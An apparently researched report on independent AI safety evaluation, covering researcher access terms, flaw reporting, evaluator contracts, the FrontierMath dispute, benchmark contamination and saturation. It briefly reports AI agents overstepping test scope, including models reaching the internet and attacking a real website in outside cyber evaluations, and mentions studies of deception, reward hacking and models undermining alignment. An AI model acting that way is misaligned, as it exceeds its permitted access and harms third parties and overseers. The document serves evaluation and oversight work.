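| Company | Had suspended researchers | Appeals process | Explicit safe harbour for security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | No |
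| Cohere | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Midjourney | Yes | Unclear | No |

They couldn't establish whether any of the six had a safe harbour for reports of safety problems, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Even OpenAI's form for reporting model behaviour had no accompanying policy or legal promise. These findings are two years old, but Anthropic's rule for credit holders was still the same in March 2026.

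The mapping also showed how companies steer research through the support they offer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere subsidised API use, while Google had no such programme. Anthropic had donated credits to NAIRR, but only for climate projects, and it excluded evaluations of its Claude models.

Harrington and Vermeulen made seven recommendations to companies and one to governments. They asked companies for:

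- subsidised API access
- fast appeals for researchers, with published criteria and response times
- a safe harbour that covers safety as well as security
- stable, clearly labelled versions of models and filters
- deeper access through a vetted programme
- ways for users to donate records of their conversations
- regular transparency reports, including how often the company penalises registered researchers

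Stable versions matter for any benchmark, since a changed filter can alter a score even when the model is the same. OffLimits had to assume that one real job in 200 resembles its tasks, and donated records could replace that guess with an estimate.

They recommended that governments create an access programme run by an independent body, so that developers no longer have the final say over who gets access. They thought this might need legislation, because some companies had been reluctant to give even the UK's AI Security Institute access to models before release.

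### Reporting a flaw to every company it affects

A benchmark that covers ten models may reveal the same flaw in several of them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for handling such cases. They say that many researchers report flaws to only one developer or not at all, although similar systems often share the same flaws.

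They propose a standard report that lists the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. For faulty outputs, they recommend including how often the problem occurs. If a model deleted emails in 30 of the 50 trials in one OffLimits family, the report would give that 60% rate with the prompts and the harness. The developer could then repeat the test to see whether a fix had lowered the rate.

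Researchers would send reports to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a delay before publication, so that attackers couldn't exploit a flaw that other companies had yet to fix. The OffLimits team would then not have to negotiate with each company separately. But the centre would hold a valuable collection of unfixed flaws, so it would need very good security.

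Longpre and Appel also want companies to let researchers report anonymously, and to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. In their version of the safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its testing rules, which favours the researcher when the facts are uncertain.

### OpenAI's review of outside cyber tests

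On 4 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside cyber evaluations had gone beyond their boundaries. In both, its models had reached the public internet while running with reduced safeguards. The incidents led OpenAI to announce a review of its rules for such tests.

In the first, the AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It named the networks they could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 19 recorded events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noticed this activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

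The second incident took place at Irregular, a security company. Its test environment was supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, which the model then attacked.

OpenAI said it would review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly partners report incidents. OpenAI didn't announce any new conditions in that statement, but evaluators who want lowered safeguards should expect questions on all these points and prepare written answers.

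A safe harbour wouldn't have settled the second incident, because OpenAI can't waive the rights of the website's owner. A team that runs agents with hacking tools should therefore check that no invented name in its tasks matches a real one, test the isolation before the first run, and tell the agents exactly which systems they may use.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains more detailed promises to outside evaluators than any company policy described above. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

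Before release, a signatory must generally have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company looked for evaluators early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and good information security. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, but it is much vaguer about access. Charnock and colleagues note that it calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not specify what any of these requires. They designed their three access levels to provide that detail.

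The provisions for testing after release are more useful to independent researchers. Signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They must publish their criteria for assessing applications and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

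Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for running tests or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

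In principle, this gives evaluators much of what Longpre and colleagues asked for. But the company still selects the evaluators, and the Code doesn't say how many are adequate. The promise not to retaliate also seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so a researcher with ordinary credits shouldn't rely on it. The OffLimits team could reasonably apply, because loss of control over AI is one of the risks the Code covers, but the company wouldn't have to choose them.

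The AI Act sets the binding rules, and a company can show that it complies by following the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show this by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

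Researchers have none of these powers, and a team that a company turns away has no right of its own to access. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and assess their risks, but as Harrington and Vermeulen observe, it doesn't set minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a right of access. It lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that the law could cover AI products built into platforms run by Microsoft, Google and Meta. Two civil society groups have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how people use its Copilot assistant. Such data could help show how common a risky situation is,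 but the law doesn't entitle anyone to test a model.

### American proposals for auditors

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with professional assessors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have given independent researchers a right of access, so the OffLimits team would have benefited only if an auditor or certifier had chosen to use its benchmark.

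President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the only outsiders it provides for are auditors.

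## Independence when the tested company supplies access or money

An agreement that protects a team's account or pays for its runs may also give the company some influence over the benchmark. The company can shift the published score without asking anyone to falsify it, so readers learn little when a team calls its work independent. It is easier to check who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who sees the tasks, who can delay or cut the text, and who can end the access. A good contract specifies all of this before the first run.

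### How each kind of control can bias a benchmark

A team that hopes for another grant has a reason to choose, from two defensible scoring rules, the one that favours the funder. In the earlier OffLimits example, the stronger model broke restrictions in 12% of trials if all trials are counted, but 18% if only those in which it had the opportunity are counted. The team should publish its scoring rule before it tests the funder's models, and the contract should fix the payment in advance so that it can't depend on the result. A benchmark author who owns shares in the company, or hopes to work there, probably has a stronger conflict of interest than one who accepts $1,000 in credits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

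A company that chooses its evaluators can favour those whose methods suit it. Agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often under attack than under ordinary pressures, so a company could get a lower figure by supporting only teams that study attacks. A company can also limit what evaluators examine. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with obtainable data. METR said in its summary that it hadn't assessed the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release its weights. Readers need at least that disclosure. A benchmark team should also insist on choosing its own tasks, models and scoring.

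If the company can see the tasks, it can train on them, perhaps by accident. The contract should forbid training on the tasks, and the team should keep some tasks that the company never receives.

A company that controls publication can bias the published record even when every team does honest work. Suppose a company supports three teams that each build their own version of OffLimits, and its model's true violation rate on tasks of this kind is 12%. The three scores will differ by chance, given the margin of error of ±6.8 points calculated earlier. If the company lets only the team with the lowest score publish, the published rate will average about 9%. Delay can also do harm, because a result that appears after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. The contract should therefore set a short review period, after which the team may publish, and list the kinds of information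 the company may remove.

A company's power to end access influences research mostly through researchers' fear of losing it. A team that needs next year's model may soften its findings about this year's. The threat is weak for a released model, because researchers can pay to use it, as the OffLimits team could for $3,000. But a team that needs a helpful-only model can get it only from the company. That team should ask for fixed access dates, a promise that the company won't withdraw access because of the results, and the right to publish whatever it has collected if access ends early.

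### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over these terms concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. The first versions of Epoch's paper didn't mention that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems.

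In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the funding and pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

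Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, while Epoch kept back the solutions to about 50. This was a sensible protection, but OpenAI had measured and announced the 25% itself, before Epoch had checked it. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may also have used a better harness and more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

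A held-out set of 50 problems is also too small for a reliable comparison. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 250 visible problems and the 50 hidden ones, its two scores could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. A gain of ten points from training on the visible problems might therefore go undetected.

FrontierMath measures mathematical skill rather than safety, which makes the effects of the contract terms easier to see. A program checks whether each answer is right, so OpenAI's funding had little chance to influence the grading, and nobody has shown that it affected the score. Trust suffered because of secrecy, OpenAI's access to the solutions, an unwritten promise, and a result that OpenAI announced before any outside check.

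A safety benchmark can have all of these problems, and it can also overstate a model's safety if the company trains on part of it. Suppose a company sees 20 of the 30 OffLimits families and trains its model on them. The violation rate in those families falls from 12% to 3%, while the rate in the ten hidden families stays at 12%. The overall rate drops to 6%, so the model appears twice as safe. The company's staff might not regard this as cheating, because teaching models to respect restrictions is part of their job. The team has to hold out whole families to detect the gap between seen and hidden ones, since training on nine mailbox tasks would probably improve the model's behaviour on the tenth.

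### Anthropic's three tiers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published more about their terms for outside evaluators than companies usually do. These evaluators do much more than run benchmarks, but they had to negotiate over the same kinds of control.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, which Reuters described in October. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second tier.

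METR is in the third tier. Its staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

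These terms changed considerably within a few weeks in METR's own reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. The review used only Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

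In that second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evidently, an evaluator under redaction terms can still publish an unwelcome judgment. The effect of a veto is harder to know, because an evaluator who expects one may write a milder draft, and the company can then benefit from the veto without using it.

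### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI has given its four assessors different tasks and terms, of which Transluce's are the best documented. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring). They will get a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, as well as raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts.

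Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

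Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. The full text goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. This protects against OpenAI's managers ignoring a bad result.

Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, and will publish two reports. Under the disclosure terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say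 so. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article.

METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a training run that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the access it agreed with OpenAI. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

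Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but working for a possible buyer is still a conflict of interest that readers should know about.

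The table compares the terms that matter most for independence.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; redactions that evaluators can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
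| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; selected models and evaluations | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods | Redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable; limits on using staff conversations |

### What critics say, and what the companies reply

Critics object most to the companies' power to choose who takes part and on what terms. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI approve team members, choose which staff the team may interview or set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' announcements support the facts the article relies on.

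Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees point out what outsiders are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee with a safety complaint.

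The access is also narrower than Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones found that OpenAI had conceded, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

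A small team may be unable to make full use of generous access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but an earlier case supports him. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

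Some of this control is reasonable because, as Anthropic points out, full publication could help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets. Evaluators can also be targets for theft. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

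Secrecy justifies security checks and narrow redactions, but it is a poor argument for letting a company approve a whole report. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over full reports. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. It does reserve the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A right to comment would deal with honest misunderstandings just as well, provided the evaluator could publish even if the company objected.

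### Testing the agreements against two standards

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is strongest on transparency, because Transluce can publish the requests OpenAI refused and say whether redactions mattered. The agreement is mixed on independence, because Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and controls its own text, but OpenAI must approve its staff. It is weakest on access, where OpenAI makes every decision.

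METR's arrangement with Anthropic does better on access and at least as well on transparency. SecureBio's arrangement is clearly the least independent, because a company that must approve a report can keep readers from learning that the report exists.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper mentioned earlier, grades the assurance that an audit provides on a scale of AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Higher levels require more access and less reliance on the company's claims, and level 4 requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper treats level 2 as a near-term goal for companies with the most advanced systems.

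The OpenAI pilots seem closest to level 1, since they last weeks or months and OpenAI selects much of the evidence. METR's work at Anthropic may reach level 2, since METR's staff can search internal systems themselves. None of these arrangements comes near level 4, because a company that wanted to hide something could keep it off the systems evaluators can see.

A benchmark of released models requires less trust in the company, but still some. A company that knows which account holds its research credits could, in principle, serve that account a more cautious version of the model. The OffLimits team could check this by rerunning its 300 tasks through an ordinary paid account, at a cost of about $600. Because the tasks are the same, the two scores should differ only by the variation between runs if both accounts get the same model. With a main score of 12%, they should agree to within about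 2.5 points.

### Which terms carry over to benchmarks

Rules about Slack, office space and staff interviews matter little to a team that only sends prompts and counts violations. The publication terms apply almost unchanged, and they matter more to a small team than to METR, which can attract press coverage if a company treats it badly.

The contract needs to define redaction more tightly for a benchmark than for a risk report. A company could reasonably remove a working attack or a detail of its filters. But if it could also remove the token budget or the model version as confidential, readers couldn't interpret the score. The contract should therefore list what the company can never redact, including the score, the number of runs, the harness and the model version.

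Transluce's ban on publishing results for internal-only models is a more serious problem for benchmark builders. Suppose the OffLimits team tests an unreleased model and finds a 25% violation rate, and the company then cancels the release or ships a retrained version that scores 12%. Under such a ban, the public would see either no result or only the 12%. If the company won't drop the ban, the team could ask for permission to publish after six months, whether or not the model has been released.

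Transluce's log of refused access requests is probably the easiest term to copy, because most companies would find it hard to object to a team reporting what it was refused. A team that asked for a helpful-only model and didn't get one can report this next to its capability score, so readers know that the model's refusals may have lowered the result.

### Ways to pay for independent work

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is about 450 times the $157,000 OffLimits budget, so few benchmark teams can expect to operate the same way.

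METR refuses money from the companies but still depends on them for access. It carried out 12 of its 15 listed capability evaluations in partnership with a company. The other three, done without company involvement, were all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If OpenAI or Anthropic ended its cooperation, METR could still test their public models, but it would lose early access and the internal information it needs for its risk assessments.

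Anthropic is also directly paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will provide embedded evaluators, but Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Direct payment gives the evaluator an incentive to keep the company as a client. A pooled fund weakens that incentive because no single company decides on the next grant, although contributing companies may still influence the fund's priorities.

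When a company funds a benchmark outright, the team should also settle early who will own it, because an owner may be able to decide who else can run the test. OpenAI, for example, owns the FrontierMath problems. When Anthropic launched its 2024 evaluation initiative, The Stack noted that it wasn't clear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry.

For a small benchmark, a mixed budget is the most realistic option. The OffLimits team could take credits from several companies and find other funding for the tasks, the human baseline and the grader. Running ten models would cost $30,000, about a fifth of the budget. If one company withdrew, the team could publish results for fewer models. It should run every model the same number of times and put the same effort into setting up the harness for each. Otherwise the companies that give the most credits will have their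 models tested most carefully, which may help or hurt their scores.

### Terms to ask for

A team with $1,000 in standard credits has little power to negotiate, but it can check the programme's terms against this list and publish any that are missing. Anyone who is offered a grant, early access or a helpful-only model should ask for these terms in writing:

- The team may disclose the company's name, the amount of support and the access it received from the day the agreement starts, and may tell everyone who writes tasks.
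- The team owns the benchmark and decides on its tasks, scoring, choice of models and conclusions.
- The company won't train on the tasks or pass them on, and never receives the held-out families.
- The company has ten business days to comment and to request redactions from an agreed list. It can't redact the score, the number of runs, the harness or the model version.
- The team may say that the company redacted something or refused access, and how this affects the conclusions.
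- Access lasts for a fixed period, and the company can't end it because of the results. If it ends early for another reason, the team may publish what it has.
- Any payment is fixed in advance, and the team discloses shares, consulting work and job offers from every company it tests.

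## Publishing a benchmark and keeping it valid

A contract can stop a funder from training on the tasks, but it doesn't bind anyone else who finds them online. Once a team publishes its tasks, web crawlers can copy them into the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and it can change a model's score even if its general ability or behaviour stays the same.

### Open, held-out and private tasks

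A team can publish every task, keep some back as a held-out set, or keep the whole benchmark private.

| | All tasks open | Some held out | All private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can others reproduce the score?** | Yes | Only on the public tasks | Only with the team's help |
| **Contamination** | Likely in time | Likely for the public tasks | Possible through API logs or a leak |
| **Hazardous material** | Anyone can read it | The team can confine it to the held-out tasks | Outsiders don't see it |

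Keeping problems private also means that fewer people can find mistakes in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems are public and that scores normally come from the private ones. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see many of the problems. Many errors remained until 2026, when OpenAI noticed more of them than it had expected.

The OffLimits team publishes 20 of its 30 families, along with the harness and the grader, and holds out the other ten. It picks the ten at random so that the two groups differ only by chance, and it reports a score for each group.

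Ten families are enough to detect only a large gap. In the earlier example, a model that had trained on the public families broke restrictions in 3% of trials on those families and 12% on the hidden ones. The margin of error on that nine-point gap is about ±12.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. FrontierMath has the same problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the rest. The test included only 48 Tier 4 problems, and even this 30-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

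The OffLimits team can get a clearer answer by running a model that predates publication. If that model breaks restrictions equally often in both groups, the hidden families probably aren't more tempting, and a gap in the new model looks more suspicious.

### Tasks that are too dangerous to publish

Publishing the main version of OffLimits would harm nobody, since it consists of mailboxes and databases with simple restrictions. Publishing the safeguard version could do harm. If 132 of its 2,000 prompts get past a product's filters, those 132 are working attacks on that product, and the other 1,868 may work on another company's model.

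The team could publish the general topics, its method of rewording requests, a few harmless examples and the success rates, and share the full set with vetted researchers. The same approach suits questions about pathogens, where the answer key may be more dangerous than the questions. Outsiders can then verify less for themselves, so at least one independent expert should check the private tasks and say so publicly.

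### How private tasks leak through API logs

Testing a closed model means sending the tasks to its developer. Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, five runs of 30 steps can put 150 copies of a task in a company's logs. If the OffLimits team tests ten models from eight companies, all eight receive the text of the held-out families, even if none of them gets the files.

Epoch AI had to accept this risk when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it* reports that Epoch ran the problems by hand through the ChatGPT website because of trouble with the API. The problems included 20 that Epoch otherwise kept from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained on them, but Epoch depended on the company's handling of the data.

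Before sending held-out tasks to a company's model, a team should find out whether the company trains on API traffic, how long it stores prompts, who can read them, and whether the same terms apply to free credits. The team should ask for a written promise not to train on the tasks and to delete them after a fixed period. For a safety benchmark, it may also need an explicit agreement about monitoring, since the company may want to keep any prompts it flags.

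Third-party hosting can reduce the leakage of benchmark tasks to model developers. A cloud provider that serves a closed model may keep the logs from the model's developer, depending on the contract between them. Kaggle can host a benchmark, but it belongs to Google, whose models the team may be testing. The tasks stay entirely private only if the team runs a model with public weights on its own machines.

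Graders can reveal even more than the tests do. The OffLimits team uses a model to search logs for violations that nobody listed, and the model's instructions describe what counts as a violation. The team should therefore run that model itself for the held-out families.

### Detecting contamination

The simplest way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's test data is to ask the developer what was in the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that only 9 of 30 models had published enough information for outsiders to judge the overlap, so researchers have developed indirect methods.

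One way to keep a benchmark out of training data is to put a canary string in every file. This is a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to filter the files out. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a document that contained it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this method depends on developers' cooperation, because a company that wants to train on the tasks can ignore the string.

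Canary strings may not keep benchmarks out of training data. According to the forum post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string from BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks. This doesn't prove that they trained on the tasks, since the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. OffLimits includes a canary string because one is easy to add, but the harness removes it before the agent opens the files so that the agent can't use it to recognise the test.

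Statistical methods look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's tasks in training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models, and they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 checks (60%). The most accurate, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect texts with similar ones the model has never seen. It measures how well the model predicts each text, combines the results across the whole set, and tests whether the model predicts the suspect texts better than the unseen ones by more than chance would explain.

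With 2,000 documents in each set, this method was right in 28 of 32 checks. A second method was right in 12, and the third flagged every set, including the half that the models hadn't trained on. Even the best method can wrongly flag a set because of a difference in style. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold, and more text than many benchmarks contain.

Contamination is even harder to detect in models trained to reason before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that most did little better than chance when contamination came at the end of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes that a later web crawl can contaminate a clean benchmark, so a clean result can go out of date.

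Researchers can look for contamination without access to a model's internals by comparing its scores on old and new tasks. In an example cited in the 2024 study of overlap, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten coding problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. A gap that wide is hard to explain without contamination, but the newer problems might also have been harder.

Researchers can reduce that doubt by writing new tasks to match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Its new test, GSM1k, has 1,000 problems that match the originals in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answer. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the most advanced ones showed little or no drop. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that imperfect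 matching could also cause such a gap.

For a small team, a held-out set is usually the cheaper version of this test. The same people write its tasks at the same time as the public ones, so the two sets are likely to match well. Writing five new OffLimits families instead would cost $20,000, and they might be more or less tempting to the model for reasons unrelated to training.

### How much leaked answers change a score

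Detecting contamination doesn't show how much it changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect by leaking answers on purpose. Its 2,048 families of programming tasks each had four possible values, and the right one depended on a private fact that the model couldn't work out. For example, a task might ask for all orders above a client's registered limit and offer four limits without saying which was registered.

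Singh then tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B on tasks in Python and in the database language SQL. He trained two versions of each model for each language. One learned the private facts for half of the families and the other learned the rest, so he could compare the same task with and without exposure. He collected 589,824 answers.

| Model and language | Without exposure | With exposure | Difference |
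|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

Rewording the tasks hardly helped, as exposure still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing the database layout or the programming interface, but keeping the underlying problem, left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. If a team reworded its public tasks to make a new test, contamination would still inflate the scores to some extent.

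Researchers can't use these figures to correct scores on other benchmarks. Singh's models were trained on each leaked record 32 times and could only guess without the leak. A real model may see a leaked task only once in training, and may be able to solve it without the leak.

Contamination may also raise scores on tasks that never leaked. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines whether training on near-copies of some tasks improves performance on others from the same benchmark. If it does, that supports holding out whole families of tasks, as OffLimits does, rather than single tasks.

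### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks also lose their value when models become too good for them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath began with 50 research-level problems, many of which took a professor or postdoctoral researcher weeks to create. Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch later removed seven of the problems and that AI models solved the other 43 in about 14 months.

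| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Astra's score is equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private problems, so Astra must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch had held back from OpenAI. Training on the shared problems therefore can't explain the result. Epoch declared the tier saturated because every problem had by then been solved by at least one model.

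ExploitBench, a benchmark of dangerous capability, has become saturated in much the same way. It tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% with the product's safeguards off, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model in this field. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill.

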